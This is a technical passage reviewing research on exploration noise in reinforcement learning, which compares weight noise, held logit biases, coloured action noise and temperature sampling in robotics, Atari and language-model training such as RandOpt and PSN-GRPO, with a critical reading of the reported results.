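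The 8% estimate is too high for real weight noise, because a noisy model normally samples its tokens as well. At temperature 1, ten draws in a row are likely to be right only if the shift reverses the gap by a wide margin. This lowers the chance to about 0.3%, still about five million times the chance from sampling alone.

The effect of a weight change on the logits also depends on the text so far, which grows with every token, so the context is never exactly the same twice in one response. Weight noise held for a whole response shifts the logits consistently only to the extent that the network responds similarly to similar contexts. If the shifts at any two of the ten words have a correlation of 0.9, the chance with greedy decoding falls from 8% to about 2.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 0.09%.

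However, the assumption that earlier spellings don't matter understates how well ordinary sampling can do. A language model conditions on its own output, so writing "colour" once may well make "favour" more likely later. In an extreme case, the first "our" reverses the gap for the nine remaining words. Ordinary sampling then gets all ten right with a probability of $0.119 \times 0.881^9$, or about 4%, which is half the figure for held noise. Sampled tokens remain in the text, so they create some persistence. I.i.d. noise is at a severe disadvantage only when the model repeats a mistake regardless of what it wrote earlier.

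Held noise works in this example because the same preference is right at every step. But British spelling also has words with "or", such as "humorous" and "vigorous". Suppose five of the ten words are of this kind and the model again favours "or" by 2 logits everywhere. The correct response now has "our" five times and "or" five times. A constant shift changes either all the choices or none of them, so it never produces this response. A shift that produces "colour" also produces "humourous". Ordinary sampling produces the correct response with a probability of $(0.119 \times 0.881)^5$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$.

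For training, each candidate also needs its own draw of the held noise, because greedy decoding under a single draw would make all the candidates identical. With separate draws, 48% of groups of eight in the original ten-word example contain both fully correct and incorrect responses.

### Early experiments with held noise

Reinforcement learning researchers studied the persistence of noise in robotics and games well before anyone applied the idea to language models. In these settings, the policy chooses an *action*, such as the force on a robot's joint, at each time step, and a complete attempt at the task is an *episode*. An action corresponds roughly to a token, and an episode to a response.

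In *State-Dependent Exploration for Policy Gradient Methods* (2008), Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber ran an experiment that varied only how long the noise persisted. A function with random parameters computed an offset from the current state (for a robot, its position and surroundings), and they added this offset to the action. In one condition they drew the function's parameters once per episode, so the same state always led to the same offset within an episode. In the other they drew new parameters at every step. When the policy and the offset function are both linear, this is the same as adding noise to the policy's weights and either holding it for the episode or redrawing it at every step.

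The policy had to move a point on a line towards zero despite random disturbances. The table shows how many episodes the policy needed to reach a set level of performance.

| Steps per episode | Redrawn noise | Held noise | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,450 | 3,350 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 9,150 | 1,850 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 9,700 | 1,050 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 8,050 | 500 | 16.1 |

The advantage of held noise grew almost in proportion to episode length. This fits the spelling example, but the reason is probably different. The policy received a reward at every step, so it didn't have to find a rare sequence of actions before it could learn. With redrawn noise, longer episodes supplied more data but also more random offsets, and it was hard to tell which offsets had improved the result. Held noise makes one change to the policy per episode, so the effect of that change is easier to detect.

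Rückstieß and colleagues also trained a simulated robot hand to catch a ball, in episodes of 500 steps. Held noise produced a precise catch in 68 of 100 training runs, compared with 7 of 100 for noise redrawn at each step. With a more advanced learning algorithm, the episodic natural actor-critic, held noise led to some form of catch in 93% of runs. However, the policy often lost the skill as exploration continued, and slightly fewer runs ended in a precise catch than with redrawn noise.

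*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) made the noise's persistence adjustable by redrawing the offset function every $n$ steps. With $n = 1$ the noise is new at each step, and with $n$ equal to the episode length this is the 2008 method. The paper found that the choice of $n$ affected performance more than the paper's other modification, which based the offsets on the policy's internal features. It also warns that an agent may explore too little in long episodes if $n$ is too large. The same might apply to a language model that writes thousands of tokens under one perturbation, since it tries only one variation.

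### Weight noise in deep networks

The 2008 experiments used small policies. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017), Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks by adding Gaussian noise to the weights at the start of each episode and keeping it until the end. Some layers of a network are more sensitive to noise than others, so they used layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, and could then apply the same noise scale to every layer.

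The other problem was how to choose that scale, because the effect of a given $\sigma$ depends on the network and changes during training. Plappert and colleagues therefore measured the distance $d$ between the choices of the noisy policy and those of the clean one, and adjusted the noise to keep this distance near a threshold $\delta$:

$$\sigma_{k+1} = \begin{cases}\alpha\,\sigma_k & \text{if } d \le \delta\\ \sigma_k/\alpha & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

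They used $\alpha = 1.01$, so the scale changed by about 1% at a time. This rule also made for fairer comparisons. On Atari video games, the usual way to explore was *ε-greedy*, which takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the best-looking action otherwise. With $|A|$ possible actions, they set the threshold to

$$\delta = -\log\Big(1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{|A|}\Big)$$

which is the distance that ε-greedy itself produces when $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and four actions, $\delta$ is about 0.078. Weight noise then changed the policy's choices by roughly as much as the baseline did, so any benefit was unlikely to come simply from using more noise.

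One task resembled the spelling example. An agent starts near the left end of a chain of states, where there is a reward of 0.001, and must reach the right end to get a reward of 1. ε-greedy failed completely on moderately long chains, while weight noise still solved them. Plappert and colleagues caution that the best strategy here is always to go right, and that weight noise would probably work less well if the right action depended on the state.

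They also tested five control tasks in which the agent receives a reward only after substantial progress. With DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, weight noise was the only method that learned to swing up a pole on a cart and to drive a car up a hill. The alternatives never reached a state with any reward, so they had nothing to learn from. Of the remaining three tasks, one was easy enough to solve without noise, and no method solved the other two.

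When rewards were frequent, weight noise mostly did no better than the alternatives, and DDPG often learned just as well without noise. The exception was a simulated running robot. With every other method it flipped onto its back and wriggled forward, but with weight noise it eventually learned a better way to move.

The Atari results are weaker than the paper's summary, which says that weight noise often outperforms action noise. In the final scores for 21 games, weight noise beat ε-greedy on 8, lost on 11 and tied on 2, where both scored zero. Many of the losses were very small, and some of the gains were large. With weight noise instead of ε-greedy, the score rose from 250 to 1,310 on Frostbite and from 1,094 to 1,672.5 on Enduro, but fell from 720 to 400 on Solaris and from 2,350 to 1,850 on Wizard of Wor. Each figure is a median of only three runs. The more favourable summary is based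 on learning curves measured with exploration noise on, which also show that learning usually started sooner with weight noise.

In *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017) let the network learn how much noise to use. They replaced each noisy weight with $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random and gradient descent adjusts both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. They tested this on 57 Atari games with three learning algorithms. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to human performance.

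| Algorithm | Median score, original | Median score, noisy weights | When the noise changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83 | 123 | Before every action |
| Dueling DQN | 132 | 172 | Before every action |
| A3C | 80 | 94 | After several actions |

These gains are substantial, but they aren't good evidence that persistent noise helps. The two largest came from DQN and Dueling DQN, which update the network and redraw the weight noise after every action in Fortunato and colleagues' set-up. Their stated motivation, however, is that one change to the weights can alter behaviour consistently over many steps. A3C keeps its noise for several steps because its gradient estimate requires a fixed policy over those steps. Comparing the rows doesn't show whether persistence is harmful either, since the algorithms differ in many other ways.

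Noisy weights also change the loss that the network minimises, so part of the benefit may not come from exploration. Fortunato and colleagues say that further work would have to separate the two effects. As training progressed, the noise shrank in the last layer in all five games they examined but grew in the layer before it in three of them.

Noisy weights also lowered scores on some games. On Hero, the average score fell from 15,176 to 6,246 with DQN and from 30,791 to 8,471 with A3C. Neither weight-noise method made real progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. Fortunato and colleagues' best score there was 57, compared with 4,753 for a human player.

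### Persistent noise without changes to the weights

If persistence is useful in itself, it should also help when the noise acts directly on the actions. One can test this with *coloured noise*, whose power at frequency $f$ is proportional to $f^{-\beta}$. White noise has $\beta = 0$ and is independent at every step. Larger exponents put more of the power into slow changes, so neighbouring values are more alike. Noise is called pink when $\beta = 1$ and red when $\beta = 2$.

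A program can generate coloured noise by splitting white noise into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplying each component by $f^{-\beta/2}$, and transforming the result back. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) generates long blocks in advance because doing this at each step would be too slow. After rescaling, any single value has the same distribution whatever the colour, so only the correlation between values over time differs.

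Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Pink Noise Is All You Need*, tested different colours of noise with two learning algorithms on a wide range of simulated control tasks. Pink noise performed significantly better than white noise. It also beat Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, a common correlated noise that is close to red, so an intermediate level of persistence worked best overall. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) reports that correlated actions also improve exploration and performance with PPO, the on-policy algorithm that GRPO is based on.

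So persistence can help without weight noise, but it may not explain everything that weight noise does. Plappert and colleagues tested Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise as a baseline, and it failed on the cart and car tasks that weight noise solved. This may be because the effect of weight noise depends on the state, whereas correlated action noise is independent of it. However, they tried only this type of correlated noise, and pink noise might have done better.

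López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, found smaller benefits from persistence in a much larger experiment. They first moved a simulated robot arm with noise alone for 50 steps at a time. The gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink noise and 61.4 cm with red noise. They then trained policies on four tasks using white noise and 48 alternatives, with 30 runs for each combination. Some alternatives had a constant colour, and others changed colour during training.

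On the simplest task, reaching a target, pink noise raised the average success rate over the course of training from 55% to 67%. When the arm had to push a block, only two of the 48 alternatives were significantly better than white noise, and two were significantly worse. None made a significant difference when a robot hand had to rotate a block, and 15 slowed learning when the arm had to pick up a block and place it elsewhere. Averaged over the four tasks, no alternative significantly improved the final success rate. López and Cruz also tested the 2020 version of state-dependent exploration, with one offset function per episode, and it had the worst average learning speed and final success.

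They suggest that persistent noise may make it harder to pick up a block, because the robot has to open its gripper and then close it, and the noise can keep the gripper open or closed for a long time. Similarly, a language model with a constant preference for "our" would misspell "humorous" as "humourous".

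## Whether the noise has to be in the weights

The coloured-noise experiments showed that noise can persist without any change to the weights. The other argument for weight noise, from Venkatkrishna and colleagues, is that it can change how tokens rank by probability, whereas temperature can't. If only weight noise could do this, it would supply contrasting responses that output methods rarely or never produce.

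### What a fixed ranking rules out

A fixed order limits how likely a low-ranked token can become. The $k$-th most likely token can't have a probability above $1/k$, because $k$ tokens are at least that likely and their probabilities add up to at most 1. The second-ranked token therefore never gets more than 50%.

In the British spelling example, "our" ranks below "or" at each of the ten words, so the chance of getting all ten right is below 1 in 1,024 at every temperature. With held Gaussian noise and greedy decoding, the chance is 8%.

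This limits the probability of a response, but the response becomes impossible only if the sampler truncates the distribution. *Top-k sampling*, for example, keeps only the $k$ tokens with the highest logits. In the pencil example, 408, 398 and 418 have logits of 4, 2 and 1, so with $k = 2$ the sampler can't write 418 at any temperature. Noise that lowers the logit of 398 by 0.6 and raises that of 418 by 0.6 would put 418 in the top two. Top-p sampling is less strict if the sampler applies the temperature first. With $p = 0.9$, it excludes 418 at temperature 1 but includes it at temperature 2, because the first two tokens together then have only 86% of the probability.

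Averaging over many noisy copies also removes much of the reordering. Suppose two tokens compete and symmetric, zero-mean noise shifts the gap between their logits. The lower-ranked token overtakes the other in fewer than half of the copies, so its average probability remains below 50%. The noise does change how choices within a response are correlated, but as the spelling example showed, a random bias added to the logits and held for a whole response has the same effect. The remaining question is whether noise inside the network reorders tokens in more useful ways than such a bias does.

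### How weight noise reaches the logits

Write $\ell(x)$ for the vector of logits after the text $x$, which consists of the prompt and the response so far. If the weight noise $\varepsilon$ is small, it changes the logits by approximately

$$\delta\ell(x) \approx J(x)\,\varepsilon, \qquad J(x) = \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial\theta}$$

The *Jacobian* $J(x)$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for token $v$ is the gradient $\nabla\ell_v(x)$, which lists how strongly each weight affects that token's logit. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the rows for two tokens are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Noise of (0.1, −0.2) then raises the first logit by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.3.

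If every weight gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the shifts of token $u$ after text $x$ and token $v$ after text $x'$ have covariance

$$\text{Cov}\big(\delta\ell_u(x),\,\delta\ell_v(x')\big) \approx \sigma^2\,\nabla\ell_u(x)\cdot\nabla\ell_v(x')$$

A held random bias gives each token the same shift in every context, and the shifts for different tokens are independent. With weight noise, the shifts depend on the context and are correlated across tokens.

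The correlation across tokens comes partly from the network's architecture. In its last step, a language model multiplies a hidden vector, typically with a few thousand entries, by an output matrix to get perhaps 100,000 logits. Noise in the earlier layers changes only the hidden vector, so it can't shift every logit independently, and tokens with similar rows in the output matrix have their logits shifted by similar amounts.

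Noise in the output matrix behaves more like a random bias. If the row for token $v$ gets noise $\varepsilon_v$, the token's logit shifts by $\varepsilon_v \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the hidden vector. These shifts are independent across tokens. The correlation between the same token's shifts in two contexts is the cosine of the angle between the two hidden vectors. If the hidden vector were always the same, this noise would be exactly a random bias held fixed across contexts.

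Dependence on context could be useful when a model makes an error in one place but not in another. Suppose a problem requires adding 30 pencils and later subtracting 50, and the model favours "+" over "−" by 2 logits at both steps. As with "colour" and "humorous", a held bias with greedy decoding never gets both signs right. Weight noise can change the second sign without changing the first. If the shifts in the logit gap at the two steps have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$ and a correlation of 0.9, this happens about 2.6% of the time. The two kinds of held noise can therefore produce different candidates, but the example doesn't favour weight noise over ordinary sampling, which gets both signs right about 10% of the time at temperature 1.

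Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested how well the linear formula predicts the effect of real weight noise. They used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. In the unchanged model's greedy responses, they found the positions where weight noise changed the top-ranked token. The table shows how often the formula predicted the same new token.

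| Noise scale $\sigma$ | Changes that the formula predicted |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The approximation is fairly good at a scale of 0.001, which Dufour and colleagues used in most of their experiments, but they measured its accuracy on fixed text. When a noisy model generates its own text, one different token changes the context for every later token, so small errors in the approximation can grow.

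The result is also little evidence of whether the noise is useful. A small training step acts through a linear shift of the logits too, so a copy with a real new skill could satisfy the formula just as well as a copy with random damage. Testing whether the context-dependent part of the shift matters requires replacing weight noise with a plain bias and comparing the results.

### Random search around a pretrained model

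Dufour and colleagues ran this comparison in response to *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026). Gan and Isola found that a large pretrained model improves on many tasks after random changes to its weights, and they attribute this to a dense "thicket" of task experts around the pretrained weights.

Their measure of density is the probability that Gaussian noise improves a model's score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

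$$\delta(m) = P_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[s(\theta+\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

One experiment used 500 noisy copies of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. As the models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of copies that at least matched the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

Gan and Isola also report that the copies become more specialised with scale. They ranked the copies on each of seven tasks and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. This number rose with model size. It is weaker evidence for specialists than it may seem, because a value of 1 means that the rankings are unrelated. If copies typically gained on one task at the expense of others, the value would exceed 1. Chance variation in the scores also pushes it towards 1, even if no copy is a specialist.

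A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests where such variety may come from. They trained a network to continue one-dimensional signals such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves. When the network had been trained on a mixture of shapes, adding noise to its weights produced many different continuations, which followed the kinds of functions in the training data. In an untrained network, small weight noise had almost no effect. So pretraining can give structure to the effects of weight noise, and the effects of a random bias on the output wouldn't obviously have that structure.

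Their method for using the copies, *RandOpt*, makes 5,000 noisy copies with noise scales of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. It scores each copy on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. For a new problem, each of the 50 writes a response, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. The linear formula is less accurate at the two larger scales, so it describes only part of what RandOpt does.

On Countdown, RandOpt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6% and that of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 64.8% to 85.0%. GRPO brought OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to 68.5% with the same training compute, but it used one response per test problem while RandOpt used 50. When Gan and Isola also let the models trained with GRPO and two other methods vote over 50 responses, accuracy rose to about 79%.

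Many of RandOpt's improvements came from formatting rather than better reasoning. Gan and Isola compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers on GSM8K before and after RandOpt. For 19.0% of the test problems, the original model had found the right number but the checker had rejected its format, for instance because the answer didn't follow a required marker. RandOpt corrected a wrong answer for another 12.3%, so about 60% of the newly accepted answers were format fixes. GRPO's gains also came largely from formatting.

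If a model often leaves out a marker, making the marker's tokens somewhat more likely may be enough to correct it, and a fixed logit bias can do that without weight noise.

### The same procedure with a frozen model

Dufour and colleagues use the name *perturb-select-vote* for the general procedure of making many perturbed models, selecting those that score best on a small set of problems, and combining their answers by vote. They first reproduced large gains with weight noise, then restricted the noise to smaller and smaller parts of the model.

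On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% without noise and 90.8% with noise in all its weights. Noise in any single block of layers gave a large part of this gain, and later blocks worked best. Even noise in one component of the first block gave at least 85% of the gain.

The smallest gains came from noise in the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weight on each earlier token. Dufour and colleagues suggest that the softmax in the attention calculation dampens this noise. A small change in a token's score changes its attention weight $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Noise in these matrices still gave 85% to 89% of the full gain. So the gain didn't depend on a coordinated change across the whole network, although these experiments still used weight noise.

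In the next experiment they left the weights alone. For each member $i$ of the ensemble, they drew a random number for every token in the vocabulary and added it to the logits:

$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Each member used the same bias at every token position and on every problem, and decoded greedily. The bias multiplies the relative probability of token $v$ by $\exp(\sigma\varepsilon_{i,v})$. With $\sigma = 2$, a token with $\varepsilon_{i,v} = 1$ becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token with $\varepsilon_{i,v} = 0$.

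For the fairest comparison, Dufour and colleagues used Gan and Isola's code, prompts and test problems, with 5,000 perturbations and 50 voters for both methods. The table shows the accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The last column shows the accuracy of a majority vote over 50 ordinary samples at temperature 0.7, with no selection.

| Task | No noise | Weight noise | Held logit bias | Temperature voting |
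|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 64.0% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

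Across this model and three Qwen2.5 models, weight noise and the logit bias were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The bias was significantly better on Countdown with the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, by 7.2 and 3.6 points, and on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, by 2.1 points. The bias was significantly worse on ROCStories with the same two models, by 1.7 and 0.7 points, and on USPTO with OLMo, by 2.8 points.

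This is strong evidence that most of RandOpt's gain doesn't require weight noise, but the count of 22 somewhat overstates how similar the methods are. Three of those ties are on USPTO, where both methods reached exactly the 31.9% that a model would get by always naming the most common class. Other comparisons were too small to rule out a useful difference. On MATH-500 with the smallest model, for example, the confidence interval ran from −3.7 to +4.0 points.

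ROCStories is one of the tasks on which the bias did worse. The model has to put five sentences, labelled A to E, in the right order, which differs from one story to the next. A constant preference for B over D is unlikely to help with that, while weight noise can change how the model responds to the sentences themselves. This may explain the bias's worse results, but the differences are small and nobody has tested the explanation.

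USPTO also shows that a higher score needn't mean a better model. In an earlier comparison with a slightly different set-up, the logit bias scored 42.7% with OLMo and weight noise scored 39.4%. But the bias scored higher because it chose the most common class more often. When Dufour and colleagues weighted every class equally, the bias scored 26.7% and weight noise scored 29.7%. A reward based only on correctness could also train a policy to choose the most common class too often.

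They also combined weight noise with a logit bias. If weight noise made useful changes that a logit bias could not, adding it to a bias should have improved the results. On nine of twelve combinations of model and task, the two together did no better than the better one alone. As a control, they added a second logit bias to the first instead of weight noise. Adding weight noise beat both the better single method and this control only on MATH-500 with the largest model, where it led the single method by three problems out of 300 and the control by one.

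### What selection and voting contribute

Dufour and colleagues relate the logit bias to *perturb-and-MAP sampling*, which adds random noise to a model's scores and then takes the option with the highest total (MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the most probable option). Drawing fresh Gumbel noise at every token gives ordinary temperature sampling, but holding Gaussian noise fixed across tokens gives a different distribution over complete responses.

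For a single choice between two tokens with similar logits, Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ acts much like a temperature of $0.83\sigma$. When one token is far ahead, the noise selects the other less often than that temperature does. At $\sigma = 2$, a token 10 logits behind is chosen about 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.24% at the matching temperature of 1.66. This partly avoids a problem Venkatkrishna and colleagues raise about high temperatures, which make all the unlikely tokens more likely and can make a response incoherent.

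A held bias has a similar problem. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the largest random number will be about 4.4, so at $\sigma = 2$ one token gets a boost of almost 9 logits at every step. If that token is already fairly plausible in many contexts, it may appear throughout the response. This may be one reason small biases did well on the Qwen models, where most of the selected members had a scale of 0.25, the smallest that Dufour and colleagues tried in the matched comparison.

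Selection can discard the members with harmful biases, but only if a member behaves on new problems much as it did on the selection problems. Dufour and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 2. Let $R_i$ be the score of member $i$ on the selection problems and $a_i(x)$ its answer to a new problem $x$, with the pairs $(R_i, a_i(x))$ independent across members and drawn from the same distribution. If $R_i$ and $a_i(x)$ are also independent of each other, the answers of the selected members have the same distribution as those of members chosen at random, because selection depends only on the scores, which carry no information about the answers.

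Ordinary sampling draws new noise for every problem. You could run temperature sampling 5,000 times on the selection problems and keep the 50 highest-scoring runs, but their advantage would not carry over to new problems. A fixed logit bias or a fixed change to the weights does carry over, so selection can help.

For OLMo, selection helped very little. On 200 new Countdown problems, the selected noisy copies averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen copies and 67.7% for the original model. The best copy beat the original by 11 points on the problems used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on the new ones. A drop of roughly this size would be expected if the copies were similar and selection picked the luckiest. If scores varied by 3 points by chance alone, the best of 2,000 copies would score about 10 points above the average.

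Voting made the larger difference, raising accuracy from about 70% for individual copies to about 91% for the group. Voting over ordinary temperature samples worked equally well, scoring 92.0% when Dufour and colleagues ran it with Gan and Isola's prompts and scoring code. This contradicts Gan and Isola's baseline, in which voting over samples raised OLMo's Countdown score only from 64.8% to 66.8%. Much of the apparent advantage of weight noise on this task therefore came from a weak baseline.

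Selection matters more when the original model is unreliable. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, temperature voting scored 24.9%, weight noise 33.2% and the logit bias 40.4%. Temperature voting trailed partly because every model used a temperature of 0.7. In the earlier set-up, it reached 34.3% at its best temperature of 0.12, fairly close to the 37.4% for weight noise. That comparison somewhat favours temperature voting, because Dufour and colleagues found the best temperature using the test problems.

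*Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (Lžičař) also found that the outcome depends on the selection method. It searched a small number of fixed directions for good perturbations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and compared them with those from a wider search. The restricted search did better in two of four tests and worse in the other two.

### From voting to training

Dufour and colleagues thank Isola for feedback on their paper, but Gan and Isola do not seem to have published a response. The revised version of *Neural Thickets* corrects noise scales and captions and adds a check on how the code generated its noise, but does not discuss logit biases.

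Both papers mainly test voting, where an answer has to be the most common one to win, whereas GRPO can learn from a single correct response in a group. Dufour and colleagues give an example in which a model chooses between A and B twice. It favours A by 0.4 logits the first time and B by 0.4 the second, and the correct response is AB. With fresh Gumbel noise, AB is the most common response, at 36%. With held noise it falls to 20%, while AA and BB each get 40%, so a large vote would almost certainly be wrong. But a group of eight candidates would still contain AB about 83% of the time, compared with 97% for fresh noise.

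A gain from voting shows that the candidates differ, since voting changes nothing if they all give the same answer. The results on Countdown therefore suggest that weight noise, a held logit bias and ordinary sampling would all produce plenty of mixed groups with OLMo. They are much weaker evidence about problems on which nearly every candidate is wrong, where a new source of candidates could help training most. If weight noise produced one correct answer among 50, that answer would lose the vote, and the papers' accuracy figures would not reflect it.

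Perturb-select-vote also has to keep each perturbation the same across problems, because the perturbation's score on old problems determines whether it may answer new ones. GRPO and DPO compare responses to the same prompt and learn from those responses directly, so Proposition 2 doesn't imply that they need the same noise on every prompt. They could use a new logit bias for each candidate response and keep it fixed throughout that response.

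Gan and Isola trained the original model to imitate responses from its noisy copies. The 50 selected copies generated 25,000 responses to 500 training problems, and the training used a subset from the harder problems. On GSM8K, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the voting group's 76.4%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.8% to 84.3%, while its voting group reached 87.1%.

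In July 2026, MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* repeated this cycle, adding new noise to each trained model. After four rounds, a single OLMo-3-7B model scored 92.9% on GSM8K. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly move the weights towards the noise that scores best, stayed just below 89% with the same compute. So responses from noisy copies can train a better model, but neither experiment compared them with responses from a held logit bias. Both also trained by imitation, which doesn't teach the model to avoid rejected responses.

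The form of the noise may matter more in training. Venkatkrishna and colleagues learned a separate noise scale for each weight. When they instead used one fixed scale for all the weights, with the same overall amount of noise, performance fell below that of ordinary GRPO. A random logit bias has even less structure, so it might also do worse than learned weight noise.

If random biases worked as well as weight noise, they would be much easier to use. One copy of the model could generate all the candidates in a batch, each with its own bias, whereas weight noise requires a different set of weights for each perturbation. A fair test would train the same model separately with each kind of noise, using the same number of candidates and keeping the noise fixed for equally long.

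## Tests of weight noise in language-model training

Researchers have only recently started to train language models on responses from copies with noise added to their weights. The two most direct tests, one by Bai and colleagues and one by Venkatkrishna and colleagues, date from 2026 and use automatic correctness checks.

### One noisy copy for each batch

Bai and colleagues call their method PSN-GRPO, where PSN stands for parameter-space noise. Each training iteration has five steps:

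1. Add independent Gaussian noise to the policy's weights, by default only in the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately.
2. Let the noisy copy write eight responses to each prompt at temperature 1.
3. Score the responses and compute advantages within each group, as in ordinary GRPO.
4. Reweight each token to correct for the fact that the noisy copy wrote it, not the policy.
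5. Update the original weights and discard the noise.

Step 4 uses *truncated importance sampling*, which caps the usual importance weights. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\tilde\theta}$ for the noisy copy, the weight of a token $y_t$ is

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\tilde\theta}(y_t)},\; C\right)$$

with $C = 10$. A token to which the policy gives 5% and the noisy copy only 0.1% has a ratio of 50, so it counts ten times.

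This correction is incomplete. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AIS*, explain that the exact weight of a response is the product of its token ratios, which can grow or shrink exponentially with length. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004, but each separate token weight is still 0.99. This difference may help exploration. Exact weights would bring the average update back to roughly what ordinary sampling gives, so the noise could only change the precision of that estimate. With separate token weights, the responses that the noisy copy favours keep most of their influence.

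Even so, the correction raised PSN-GRPO's average pass@256 from 74.3% to 76.9%. The right cap isn't obvious, though. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on a different source of mismatch, the weights became increasingly uneven with a cap of 10, while a cap of 2 suppressed too much of the correction.

Bai and colleagues also tested two ways of adjusting the noise scale during training. The first, from Plappert and colleagues, compares the noisy and clean policies after each batch and adjusts the noise for the next one, so a hard batch can set the noise for an easy one. In the second, the clean policy first generates two trial responses to each prompt. If their similarity and the policy's confidence together exceed the past average, the noise increases by 1% for the current batch. Otherwise, it decreases by 1%. Generating the trial responses slows training by about 8%.

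Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 was 74.7% for GRPO, 77.1% for a fixed noise scale, 75.1% for the delayed rule and 79.5% for the immediate rule. Both rules keep the scale within 20% of its starting value. The 4.4-point gap between them is a bit surprising for such small adjustments, and chance variation between training runs may account for part of it.

All eight responses in a group come from the same noisy copy of the model, so they still differ only because of token sampling. The noise can help by making a rare correct step likely enough to be sampled, but noise that makes the model worse on a prompt affects the whole group.

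### The comparison with temperature

Bai and colleagues compared PSN-GRPO with ordinary GRPO, tuning the temperature for GRPO in two ways. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.7, and they also varied the temperature at which a GRPO-trained model answered the test problems. The table shows pass@256 for the best training temperature and the best test temperature.

| Benchmark | Average response length (tokens) | PSN-GRPO | Best training temperature | Best test temperature |
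|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 738 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 923 | 80.1% | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 1,030 | 62.2% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 1,978 | 81.6% | 72.7% | 71.7% |

They conclude that the advantage of weight noise grows with response length, as their argument about accumulating token noise implies. Four benchmarks are weak evidence for such a trend. On AIME 2025, responses are longer than on OlympiadBench, but the gain is smaller. On AMC 2023, every method solves nearly every problem, so weight noise has little room to do better. The evidence for the trend therefore comes mainly from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so the lead of 8.9 points amounts to fewer than three problems. With 64 attempts per problem instead of 256, the lead over the best training temperature was only 0.6 points.

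The AIME results also vary between comparisons. In the test of the adjustment rules, PSN-GRPO with the same fixed noise scale of 0.004 scored 74.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for GRPO, and 65.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 61.8%. Its advantage was 2.0 points on AIME 2024, down from 8.9 in the other comparison, and 3.6 points on AIME 2025, up from 0.6. Averaged over both contests, the advantage was about 3 points in this test and 5 in the other comparison. These averages are probably a better guide than the 8.9 points alone.

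Pass@256 is also a generous measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. More varied responses can therefore raise the score without any improvement in reasoning.

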